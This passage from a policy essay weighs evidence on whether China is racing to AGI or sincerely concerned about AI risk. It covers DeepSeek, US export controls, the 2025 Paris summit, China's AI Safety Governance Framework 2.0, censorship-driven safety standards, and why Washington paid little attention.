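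Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The commission's key findings on AI support a weaker claim. According to them, China was advancing rapidly and wanted AI for military uses such as drones, data processing and decision-making, but was having "mixed success". The United States was ahead in models, computing capacity and advanced chips. The findings do not cover what Chinese leaders feared from AI or how China governs it, although CSET's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* had included testimony to the commissioners on governance.

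The commissioners came closest to accusing China of insincerity in a passage on diplomacy. In late 2023 the United States and China had agreed to limited cooperation on several subjects, including AI, military communication and drugs. The commissioners wrote that China had since kept working against American policies "without changing its own behavior". That warning is relevant to anyone deciding whether to trust Chinese statements about AI, but the commissioners were judging the whole relationship. On AI, the cooperation had so far produced only the one meeting in Geneva, and China made no promises there that it could have broken.

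A journalist who went through the 793-page report on the day it came out found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it. He found no evidence for Helberg's claim. He also noticed that the commissioners defined AGI both as AI as good as people and as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, so it was unclear what the project was supposed to achieve.

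One reader objected that the journalist had relied on China's 2017 plan, which could reveal little about any policy that leaders might since have adopted in private. The journalist answered that the commission's failure to produce evidence was itself informative. But the commission received classified briefings and could put what it learned into a classified annex, so the lack of public evidence does not prove that it had none. Still, the commissioners were asking Congress for a crash programme, and they published nothing showing that China had one.

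### What DeepSeek's models showed

Two months later the Chinese company DeepSeek gave Americans much better evidence that China could compete. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei described what DeepSeek had done. His company, Anthropic, sells competing models and had a stake in the debate, but he gave enough detail for readers to follow his reasoning.

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. V3 was trained on large amounts of text and came close to the leading American models on some important tasks. Amodei considered it the real innovation, mainly because DeepSeek's engineers had found more efficient ways to train and run it. R1 added a second stage of training, in which the model practised tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and learned to reason at length before answering. OpenAI had done much the same a few months earlier with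 its o1 model. R1 attracted far more attention than V3, and Amodei suspected this was partly because users could read its reasoning, whereas OpenAI hid o1's.

The other reason was the price. DeepSeek said that training V3 had cost about $6 million, and many people compared this with the billions that American companies were spending. Amodei objected that they were comparing one training run with the budgets of whole companies. His own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He also guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling by a factor of about four each year, so a model equal to the American models of a year earlier should cost about a quarter as much. V3 was weaker than those models, and he estimated that this should halve the cost again, so even an eighth of the cost would have been normal.

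Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, for a good deal less money. The fall in cost was expected, but it was new for a Chinese company to achieve it first. DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, though he could not confirm this.

All this is strong evidence of Chinese laboratories' capability. It refuted the beliefs that they could only copy American work and that a shortage of chips had left them unable to compete. But it doesn't show whether they worry about AI risk, since a team that feared a catastrophe could have built the same model, with the same test scores, as a team that had never thought about one.

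The Chinese government's next steps are more relevant. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes how DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, soon met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping. The leadership then pushed harder for China to use AI throughout its economy and to stop depending on foreign technology. This supports the view that China was competing in earnest, but it does not show that the government was trying to build AGI before the Americans, or how much the leadership worried about the risks.

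DeepSeek released R1 openly, so anyone could run a copy outside the company's control. Yoshua Bengio had warned that openly releasing ever more powerful models could lead to catastrophe. Fu Ying, China's former vice minister of foreign affairs, replied in February 2025 that open models might be easier to misuse, but that their transparency helped people find problems. Her argument also suited China's commercial interests, because many of the leading open models are Chinese. But American and European companies release open models too, so the practice does not reveal a specifically Chinese attitude.

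The other feature was the model's weak safeguards. Schneider (2025), in *ChinaTalk*, interviewed Amodei about how readily DeepSeek's model produced information about biological weapons. This is better evidence than a mathematics score because it concerns how a developer handled a danger already known to people in the field, and it suggests that DeepSeek was not careful about that danger. The cause might have been indifference, haste, a small safety team or the lack of any rule requiring such safeguards, and outsiders cannot tell which. None of these would show what the Party leadership thought.

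### What Western commentators said it proved

American shares lost more than $1 trillion in value on 27 January 2025, and within days politicians and analysts were citing DeepSeek in support of incompatible policies. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, reported that Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call for our industries". But when a reporter asked him whether it was a national security threat, he said no. The Internet Governance Project (2025) quotes him as calling it "a very good development" because it would make AI cheaper. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at CSET, told Meyer that national security officials would be less pleased.

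Senator Josh Hawley proposed to ban trade with China in AI technology, American investment in Chinese AI companies and research by American companies in China, according to Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. He was trying to protect an American lead, but bans this broad would also have made it harder for companies from the two countries to work together on safety.

The sharpest disagreement was about export controls on chips. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027 and require millions of chips. If China could get those chips, he wrote, both it and the United States would have such systems, and China could put more of its talent and money into military uses and perhaps take a commanding lead. If it could not, the United States and its allies might gain a lasting lead, because AI systems would help build better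 ones. He therefore thought DeepSeek's success made the controls more important.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) concluded nearly the opposite, that the controls might be speeding China up by forcing its engineers to do more with fewer chips. Amodei rejected this because he thought DeepSeek had not faced a much greater chip shortage than its American competitors. Bresnick thought it was too early to tell. He estimated that the controls had so far cut China's capacity to train models by only 10 to 15 per cent and might need another year or two to have their full effect.

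Neither side in this argument needed a view on whether China feared AI. Amodei worried that an authoritarian government with a record of human rights violations and aggression would become much harder to restrain. He wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's staff as adversaries, and that they seemed to be curious researchers who wanted to make useful technology. He did not accuse the Chinese government of faking concern about AI, or ask whether any real concern might make an agreement possible alongside the controls. His essay is often grouped with the positioning reading, although it supports only the claim that China is racing.

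On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had placed requirements on companies developing powerful models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump had made his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that R1 proved Trump right. As quoted in Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order*, he wrote that Biden's order "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same. (Obviously not.)"

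Meyer pointed out in the same week that China had adopted extensive safety regulations for AI companies. David Sacks was wrong if he meant that Beijing left its AI companies alone, as the internet regulator's constant testing showed, but right if he meant that China had no binding rules aimed at catastrophic risks from frontier models. He used the word "obviously" without making this distinction, and he offered no evidence about what Chinese officials intended to do next.

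### Paris, February 2025

Three weeks after Trump revoked the order, governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, the successor to the meetings at Bletchley Park and in Seoul. The American vice president, J. D. Vance, told them that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." Singer and colleagues note that he did not dismiss the risks entirely, but he made clear that the administration's priority was now "AI opportunity".

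China signed the Paris summit's closing statement, on inclusive and sustainable AI, along with France, India and dozens of other countries. The United States did not sign, and neither did Britain, which was worried about AI's dangers and had hosted the summit at Bletchley Park. Signing was therefore a poor measure of a country's concern, and China's signature in Paris is even weaker evidence of concern than its signature at Bletchley, where the text had at least named the danger.

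At a side event, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. They presented a document calling for early warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The American government had stopped using such language, and neither France nor India had mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control when they announced their own safety institutes in January.

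A Chinese group with some government support was now speaking more plainly about catastrophe than the American vice president. People who believed that China shared Western concerns could take this as evidence that they were right. A sceptic could answer that the Americans had stepped back from leading on safety and China was taking their place. Singer and colleagues likewise wrote that the change in American policy might let China take over some of the leadership of international work on safety.

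### The case for positioning from Chinese sources

Few if any China specialists argued outright, from Chinese documents, that the safety talk was only positioning. Those who came closest reached mixed conclusions. Singer and colleagues studied the new association using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language texts, and judged that the government's backing for it "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". This assessment of the leadership was more guarded than the one Singer had made eight months earlier.

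Several details supported it. The association seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. It mainly represented China abroad, whereas British and American institutes tested models. Its website was only in English. Its English name put "safety" before "development", and its Chinese name reversed the order. The three researchers thought the reversal might be meant to stress safety to foreigners and development at home. Even so, they did not doubt the sincerity of the experts who ran the association.

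The case for positioning can also draw on a saying among Chinese policy advisers that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. If officials believe it, they will put development first whenever safety would slow it down, which is a good reason to doubt that China would agree to pause. But officials can rank the danger from AI second and still fear it, so the saying doesn't show that their safety talk is insincere. Vance put opportunity ahead of safety in Paris, and nobody took his speech as proof that he was using safety to gain an advantage.

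The lack of binding rules is a stronger argument. By the middle of 2025 China still did not require developers to test frontier models for catastrophic risks. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, had signed safety commitments through an industry alliance, but these were voluntary. The absence of rules alone did not set China apart from the United States, which had just revoked its own main order on AI. But American officials said openly that they thought fears about AI were exaggerated, and they regulated accordingly, whereas Chinese officials spoke of grave risks that they did not yet regulate. That is consistent with the talk being for show, but also with a government that was worried but undecided, or one whose ministries were slow. In 2025 outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

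China might also gain from talks that slow its rival. If both countries stop at the same time, the one that is ahead gives up more, and the other gains time to catch up on chips and methods. Bill Drexel of CNAS suggested in 2023 that Chinese leaders might come to see strict international safety rules this way. The idea is plausible because Chinese leaders could believe the warnings about AI risk and still prefer a pause for this reason.

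A wish to delay rivals, though, is a weak explanation for what China did in 2025. Safety talk can slow a rival only if the rival is listening, and after January the American government was removing restrictions and promising to win. China still launched its association in February, and its officials kept talking about the risks. A desire for status or influence explains this better, and so does real concern. An offer from China of an agreement with inspections would count against the delay motive, because inspections would restrict Chinese developers too. The documents China had signed or issued by then contained no such offer, so they could not help settle the question.

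### An administration with less reason to ask

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Its first line said that the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance in AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The administration planned to remove regulations, speed up data centre construction, discourage states from regulating AI and buy more AI for the government, especially the armed forces. In December Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Fortune's *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026) quotes the order's argument that American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

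The word "race" had changed its meaning. Aschenbrenner, the commission and Amodei all meant a contest to build a system so powerful that the winner might dominate the loser. Transformer reports that some senior members of Biden's administration had come to see it similarly. Under Trump, opinion was divided. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks described a race for customers, saying that winning meant having the world run on American technology instead of Chinese. He argued that it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

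David Sacks used the narrow gap between the US and China to argue for less regulation. PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun* quotes him as saying that China was perhaps only three to six months behind, which the White House later explained referred to models, not chips. CIO Dive reported that he also told an audience of technology executives that their side was losing the public argument to "AI doomerism" and that they should organise and speak up for the industry.

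For officials who thought this way, it no longer mattered much whether China took catastrophic risk seriously. Someone who expects superintelligence soon urgently needs to know whether the other side would slow down to keep control of it, but someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no such need. In these officials' view, if Chinese leaders feared a catastrophe, they were making the same mistake as the American "doomers", and their caution might even help American companies. If they only claimed to fear one, they were trying to trick Americans into regulating themselves. The officials saw nothing to negotiate in either case. Evidence of Chinese concern therefore received much less attention in Washington, although nobody had refuted it.

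The people and offices that might have examined such evidence also lost influence. The founding director of the US AI Safety Institute resigned soon after Trump took office. In June 2025 the Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though many of its functions remained. The United States had promised $11 million to an international network of AI safety institutes, including $3.8 million through the Agency for International Development, which the administration had largely dismantled. The Commerce Department had also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of the new Chinese association, on a trade blacklist. Singer and colleagues saw little American interest in dealing with the association.

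The Action Plan appeared as the annual World AI Conference was bringing Chinese and foreign experts together in Shanghai. Samm Sacks, a China specialist who attended, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting complained about the plan's opening line, because it made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails. This is one remark from an unnamed person, but it suggests that opponents of guardrails in China could argue much as David Sacks had in the United States, where he justified fewer rules for American companies by saying that China would obviously not restrain its own.

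## The case that China worries about different risks and pursues different aims

Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar who edits the translation project DigiChina, also went to the Shanghai conference of July 2025. Soon after his return, he told Hendrix (2025), in *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, that people at Chinese AI events talk more about manufacturing and power systems, while people at American ones talk more about large models, catastrophic risks and superintelligence.

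In 2025 and early 2026, several China specialists concluded from such differences that Americans on both sides of the argument were projecting their own ideas onto China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution mainly argued that people who said Beijing was racing to build AGI assumed it wanted what OpenAI and Anthropic wanted. Alex Colville of the China Media Project argued that people who said Beijing shared Western fears assumed a Chinese regulator and a safety researcher in Berkeley meant the same thing by *anquan*. The two criticisms rest on different evidence, so a reader can accept either one without the other.

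### A national plan without AGI

The specialists' main evidence about China's aims was the AI+ initiative, a national plan to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, education, science and government. According to Transformer, the plan did not mention AGI or superintelligence. It followed the pattern of Internet+, a 2015 initiative to bring the internet into traditional industries, and its most urgent aims were to boost the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI, but only in a promise to "explore development paths" for it, which commits the state to no particular approach. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", so the promise may not commit the state to AGI either.

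Matt Sheehan argued on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, that AI+ would fit badly with a secret crash programme. Beijing was telling local officials to subsidise uses of AI that suited their area, even though American export controls had left China short of advanced chips. If Beijing needed those chips for one giant project, he said, it would probably not encourage officials everywhere to use them up on hospitals and factories. He did not rule out a hidden data centre in western China, and he hoped American intelligence agencies were looking for one.

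A government can leave a goal out of a public document, so the missing mention of AGI is weak evidence by itself. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, therefore proposed three signs to watch for. He expected that a government racing towards AGI would import as many advanced Nvidia chips as it could, pool the computing power of companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and stop its laboratories from giving away their best models. In February 2026 he found none of these signs. Beijing was restricting imports of Nvidia's H200 chip to protect Chinese chipmakers. Its national computing network was a long-term effort to make better use of scattered data centres, and officials were promoting open models.

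These are good tests for a sprint, but they could miss a slower pursuit. A government that expected the contest to last fifteen years might restrict H200 imports to avoid depending on a rival's chips. The third indicator may also be changing. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* mentions public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models, although lab leaders said the government had not pressed them to close any models. Beijing could have several motives for such a restriction, but Chan had said in advance that a change of this kind would be a reason to take notice.

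Chan also thought Chinese leaders cared less about AGI than Americans did because they were unsure whether today's methods could produce it and did not believe that the first country to get there would win everything. At a meeting at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI, said that Chinese teams could quickly copy a technical path once someone had proved that it worked, and could sometimes do better. His remark is better evidence of the industry's confidence than of the Politburo's. Chan also argued that Beijing regards AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which no country "won". This explanation has official support, since China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet in People's Daily.

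Chan was less convincing about the Politburo's own use of the term. In spring 2023 the Politburo called for the development of either AGI or general-purpose AI, depending on the translation. The sceptic in ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an imagined debate about whether China is racing, concedes that this "should make us think". GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* described the call as part of a new plank of Chinese industrial policy. Chan answered that People's Daily had later explained the term as the opposite of "specialised" AI. But in the passage he quotes, the newspaper also equates it with "strong AI", which can generalise and draw inferences as people do. That is close to what most Western researchers mean by AGI, though it leaves out the runaway self-improvement that some of them expect.

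What China's leaders would do with more chips may depend on whether they chose this course or the chip shortage forced it on them. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan says that necessity explains part of it. Four American companies had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, and Chinese companies lacked the money and chips to compete. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion in total, according to Transformer, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. If shortage is the main reason, Beijing's interest in AGI could grow as China's chip supply does. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI told Transformer that spreading AI also suits China's industrial base and its large supply of mid-level engineers. If so, officials might stick to it even with more chips. While the shortage lasts, nobody outside the leadership can tell how much each reason matters.

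### Schmidt's second account of China

The best-known convert was Eric Schmidt, whose 2017 speech had helped to start the American talk of a race. In April 2025 he was still warning a House committee about the race. He said every American would soon have the equivalent of an Einstein in their pocket, and asked what would happen if that Einstein were Chinese. On 19 August he and Selina Xu, a technology analyst, wrote in a New York Times opinion article, excerpted on the blog New Savanna (2025), that nobody knew how soon AGI would arrive and that Silicon Valley's fixation on it was causing companies to neglect existing technology. They said China was "far less concerned with creating A.I. powerful enough to surpass humans".

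Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* treated their article and one that Webster had just published on chip controls as signs that the previous year's coherent American outlook was breaking up. But Schmidt was still thinking about how to beat China. He and Xu warned that the United States could fall behind because it was obsessed with the wrong goal. In December, Schmidt (2025) argued in *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race* that the country could stay ahead only by competing on all fronts. He also seems to have believed that the two countries should work together on some dangers. Webster wrote that Schmidt had gone to Shanghai in July and reportedly argued there that the safety of highly capable models required American and Chinese cooperation.

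In The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, were more critical of the idea of a US-China race to AGI. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and expected current methods to fall short of it. They argued that the real race was between American companies, which used the fear of Chinese AGI to resist regulation. They also thought China was eager to cooperate on risks and that the United States should take advantage of this.

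Those two conclusions are less compatible than they seem. If Chinese advisers don't expect AGI soon, they also have less reason to fear losing control of it soon. Several people in Shanghai told Webster that they expected the dangers to appear first in American models, because those were further ahead. An official who believes this can sincerely accept that the risk exists and still see no need to act yet. Evidence that China is not racing therefore weakens the case for the United States to race, but it doesn't show that Beijing would want an agreement to prevent a loss of control.

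In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience in China, used game theory to argue for cooperation. He wrote that Washington treated AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. He preferred to compare it to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. He wrote that the United States was chasing the stag of superintelligence by itself while China collected hares by putting AI to use in factories, hospitals and schools. The comparison captures the difference in aims, but it assumes that no country can build superintelligence alone. People who believe in a race to superintelligence think one country could well do so.

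### The companies that say they want AGI

Chan acknowledged the strongest evidence against his view, which is that the heads of China's leading AI companies say they are trying to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that AGI was the company's destination. Zhang Peng has said that Zhipu's original purpose was to explore what AGI ultimately is, and Yang Zhilin said he named his company Moonshot because he saw AGI as a moonshot. In the autumn of 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the industry now considered AGI a certainty and that he expected AI to go on to a superintelligence capable of "iterative self-improvement". The Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous, but Wu's explanation made his meaning clear.

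The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* took Wu's speech and DeepSeek's success as signs that the Party-state now saw AGI as both attainable and necessary. It argued that Beijing was combining the pursuit of AGI with the spread of AI applications. Wu's speech is weak evidence of the Party-state's view, because he was presenting Alibaba's plans, not speaking for the Party. Xi has met Liang, and Premier Li Qiang has met the founder of MiniMax, another company that seeks AGI. The leadership therefore presumably knows what these companies want, but it can welcome successful companies without adopting their goals.

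CSET made a better objection in a reply to Schmidt. It agreed that China was ahead in putting AI to use, but said the state was also sponsoring several routes to AGI. These include large models like DeepSeek's, systems modelled on the brain, and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world through robots and other machines. Leading Chinese scientists, among them Zhang Yaqin and Tan Tieniu, consider embodied AI the most likely route to an early form of AGI. If they are right, the robots that other specialists count as practical applications are also AGI research, and nobody can infer Beijing's aims by dividing its spending between applications and AGI research.

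CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* went further, describing AGI as a goal of Chinese companies, institutes and the national government, and saying that DeepSeek's rise confirmed a race to build it. State-backed laboratories alone are not enough evidence of a race. Chan accepts that local governments support AGI institutes, including one in Beijing under Zhu Songchun, who doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. Governments fund long-term research into many things they are not hurrying to build, such as fusion reactors. According to the sceptic in ChinaTalk's debate, China's much-publicised AI "megaproject" spent only about $300 million, divided among dozens of small projects.

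ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* sets out another reply from Americans who believe there is an AI race. If the decisive step is automating AI research itself, whoever does that first wins, and it hardly matters how many Chinese factories use AI. On this view, a few companies with AGI ambitions matter more than the whole AI+ initiative. The article adds that, on current assessments, China was not close to automating AI research.

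By early 2026 the Chinese government had no visible crash programme to build AGI, and it was using most of its influence to spread AI through the economy. However, several of China's best companies were trying to build AGI with much less money than their American rivals, and it is unknown what the leadership would do if one of them came close. The evidence on aims therefore does not establish the broader claim that China is not racing to AGI.

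### The association and the study session

The evidence on risks came from four Chinese measures in 2025. The first was the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese experts launched at the Paris summit in February. Singer and colleagues noticed that its founders had returned to the first AI safety institutes' concern with catastrophic risks from advanced systems, while many newer institutes had turned to harms such as bias and privacy violations. The association also let China discuss catastrophic risks outside the United Nations, where it usually prefers to negotiate.

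The association's structure is less reassuring. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research institutes under the industry ministry, and its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. With a network, the Party did not have to choose one institution to lead on AI safety, and the government did not have to impose new duties on developers. The most surprising member was an industrial development centre with little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggested that it might provide administrative support, or argue for development among members who cared more about safety. Some members had run their own tests on models, including whether they would help users make dangerous chemicals, but the quality of those tests was sometimes unclear.

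Sheehan's test for such a body was its mission and powers. The association's mission was close to what Western safety researchers would have chosen, but it had almost no powers. This fits the different-concerns reading fairly well, because it suggests that the government accepts the subject as legitimate without making it a priority, but it fits the positioning reading equally well.

In April the Politburo held a study session on AI. At these sessions, members hear from experts and Xi speaks. Western analysts drew opposite lessons from it. Chan noted that Xi called AI a strategic technology that would lead a new round of industrial transformation, and that he did not mention AGI. Singer and colleagues took a speech by Xi, apparently this one, as a sign of the association's influence. The new phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" also seems to come from the official account of the session.

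Both lessons can be right, since leaders may expect great benefits and great dangers from a technology without thinking in terms of AGI. The session is better evidence of concern than a speech to foreigners would be, because Xi was addressing the Party's own leaders. The phrase "unprecedented risks" shows that the leadership thought the risks were large, but it could refer to unemployment, foreign subversion, cyberattacks or a system that escapes control.

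### The Action Plan of July 2025

Singer and colleagues had named the July conference in Shanghai as an early test of the association's influence in China. They wanted to see how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference, and the government released its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July, three days after the American plan.

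Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke considered the plan a meaningful step, and quoted its call for global solidarity to develop AI while keeping it safe, reliable, controllable and fair. Webster was less impressed, calling much of it "pretty fluffy language" that did not commit the Chinese government to anything specific, and noting that no other government had signed it. Its drafters wrote mainly about the United Nations, developing countries, infrastructure and data sharing. They favoured open-source AI but also wanted AI to stay controllable, and Webster could not work out how they meant to achieve both.

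Little of the evidence that Singer and colleagues had asked for had appeared. A senior leader had taken part, but the plan led to no concrete commitment on catastrophic risk. Webster considered China's existing AI rules coherent and well enforced, but he knew of nothing in them that seriously dealt with existential risk from a superintelligent system. His criticism was more precise than the common claim in Washington that China didn't regulate AI at all.

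The American plan had the words "Winning the race" on its cover, so the Chinese plan looked cooperative by comparison. A government can easily gain that advantage with a document that binds nobody, and the Chinese plan is the best example from 2025 for anyone who thinks Chinese safety talk is about status.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, released in September, was much more detailed. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, gave the fullest Western reading of it. The internet regulator guided the project, and two bodies under the regulator, including the standards body TC260, published the framework. Contributors included government-linked technical institutes, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. The framework listed nearly thirty risks and paired them with technical countermeasures.

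Sheehan and Singer thought three changes from the 2024 version were especially important. The first concerned open models, which the Chinese government had generally supported. The drafters now warned that criminals could use them to train "malicious models", and that a defect in one widely used model could spread to every product built on it. Sheehan and Singer called this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of such risks. The drafters proposed only to assess more carefully how security flaws spread, which would do little to stop a criminal who had already downloaded a model.

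The second change was a longer discussion of AI's effects on society. The drafters wrote about a significant fall in demand for traditional labour, people becoming emotionally dependent on humanlike chatbots, and students and researchers losing the ability to think for themselves. This is some of the best evidence that Chinese experts rank risks differently from Western safety researchers, but their ranking has changed over time. At a dialogue that Sheehan helped to run in early 2024, the Chinese scholars ranked unemployment second to last among about eight risks. He thought they trusted economic growth to solve the problem, as it had after state industries laid off millions of workers in the 1990s. By late 2025, people in China were telling him that the government had become more worried about jobs.

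The third change was the discussion of catastrophic risk. The drafters warned that extremists and terrorists might use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and they advised developers to keep such sensitive material out of training data. They described the danger as a "loss of control" over weapons knowledge, meaning that the knowledge might spread, not that an AI system might escape. They discussed human control over AI systems separately, at the top of a new appendix on trustworthy AI. They said people should keep the power to make final decisions at critical stages, and they recommended circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

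A rule that people should make the final decision would also make sense for a bank's lending software. The emergency shutdown mechanisms are closer to what Western safety researchers have in mind. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, understood them that way, writing in a Chinese-language commentary that the new version had brought existential risks into policy, including AI that develops uncontrollable behaviour.

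Sheehan and Singer also asked whom the framework was for, because its audience affects how much it can reveal. Both versions came with an official English translation, and the drafters said they wrote the first to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice, which suggests a foreign audience. But the regulator released version 2.0 during a domestic event, China's annual cybersecurity week, rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, where China presented a vague proposal for international cooperation on AI+. Officials had also used the first version at home. Within four months, TC260 had drafted a list of the technical standards needed to implement it. Ten days after the second version appeared, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

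The argument that the framework was mainly domestic is persuasive, and it makes the framework harder to explain as positioning than the Action Plan was. But it doesn't show that tests for catastrophic risk were coming soon. The standards already in force that Sheehan and Singer could name dealt with labelling AI-generated content, long a priority for the regulator. Sheehan and Singer acknowledged that the framework was not binding, that control of political content was likely to stay at the forefront of Chinese regulation, and that Beijing still gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

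Their article also suggests that the Party might have its own reason to fear a loss of control, because AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's. A leader who cares only about keeping power would then want some of the same safeguards as a researcher who cares about humanity, at least against a system that obeys nobody, but the two would disagree about a system that obeys the Party perfectly.

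### What Chinese regulators enforce

Colville's critique, aimed partly at Sheehan and Singer, appeared on the China Media Project's site in the weeks before the framework was released. His main example was the safety commitments major Chinese AI companies had signed in December 2024. Singer had seen a "surprising consensus" in them between Chinese and foreign developers about safeguards. Colville thought the consensus was imaginary and looked at what the companies would have to test for.

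Colville found his answer in the regulator's generative AI standard, which put political violations at the top of its list of risks. The standard required each developer to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. A body involved in drafting it had helped write a set of sample questions, which tested, among other things, whether a model would accept that advocating human rights could threaten state power and that academic research or public art could amount to terrorism. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed the commitments also contributed to the standard. Colville concluded that the companies probably understood "AI safety" in their pledge in the same political way.

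He then tested three Chinese models himself by asking them in English to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's efforts instead. Alibaba's named some but added official talking points. Zhipu, whose chief executive had signed the scientists' red lines in Beijing, had also built a model that denied that Taiwan had ever democratized.

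Colville was right about what Chinese regulators enforced, and Sheehan and Singer did not claim otherwise. His inference about the companies is weaker, because a company that has to pass a censorship test may also worry about biological weapons, and the test doesn't show whether it does. Two scientists who had written about international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan also contributed to the standard. Colville took this as a sign that the standard reflected mainstream Chinese thinking. It could equally mean that people with a real interest in catastrophic risk have to work inside a system that puts politics first.

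His strongest point was about values. Some Western safety writers consider AI that helps an authoritarian government control information and shape opinion a catastrophic risk in its own right. If they are right, some of China's safety rules make one catastrophe more likely while guarding against others. This does not show whether Beijing takes mass death or the loss of human control seriously, because those are separate risks. But it gives Western governments a reason to be careful about endorsing Chinese "AI safety" as a whole, even where they want the same protection against losing control of AI.

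### Why Washington took little notice

The Chinese evidence of 2025 was in several ways stronger than that of 2023. In 2023, a Chinese vice minister signed a text at Bletchley Park that the British hosts wanted, for an international audience. In 2025, Xi spoke to the Politburo, and a domestic standards body published a framework that named both the misuse of open models and the loss of human control, and proposed countermeasures. But the Bletchley signature changed how many Western politicians talked about China, while mainly specialists noticed the framework.

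Part of the difference was in how the evidence reached people. The British government had staged a summit, invited journalists and needed to defend inviting China, so it had good reason to publicise China's signature. No Western politician had a stake in a technical document from TC260. The document also came from the Cyberspace Administration, China's chief internet censor. American officials who had heard of the agency probably knew it for the rules that Colville described, and could easily assume that "safety" meant censorship in this document too.

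The finding that China had different aims got attention in Washington, but officials could accept it without changing course. The Trump administration already described the contest as one over whose technology the world would use. Evidence that Beijing was concentrating on applications and open models made China look like a stronger competitor in that contest, as did CFR's figure that nearly half of new Chinese manufacturing equipment had built-in AI features such as machine vision. Schmidt's articles show how someone could stop believing in a Chinese sprint to AGI and still call for an American victory.

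Bill Drexel, by then at the Hudson Institute, took a similar position in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel 2026). He doubted that either country would gain a lead large enough to dominate the other, and thought Washington was paying too much attention to that prospect. He was more worried about cheap Chinese models that spread the Party's values abroad. He saw some room for limited agreements that served American interests, but dismissed as idealistic the scientists' meetings and joint testing exchanges typical of Track II dialogues.

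The race story was also useful to people who wanted something from the government, in a way that an article about Chinese technical standards was not. Samm Sacks told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals for the American plan, and cited competition with China as a reason for faster data centre construction and looser copyright rules.

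The specialists' caution made their findings easier to set aside. Xu said on the podcast that it was hard to know what China's top leaders were thinking, and Webster called himself agnostic about whether existential risk was a serious issue. Sheehan and Singer wrote only that Beijing "may be giving real weight" to what had been mostly symbolic talk about safety. These statements accurately described the evidence, but an official who already believed in an AI race with China could read them and see no reason to change policy.

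## How Western opinion divided in 2026 over a China that would talk but not slow down

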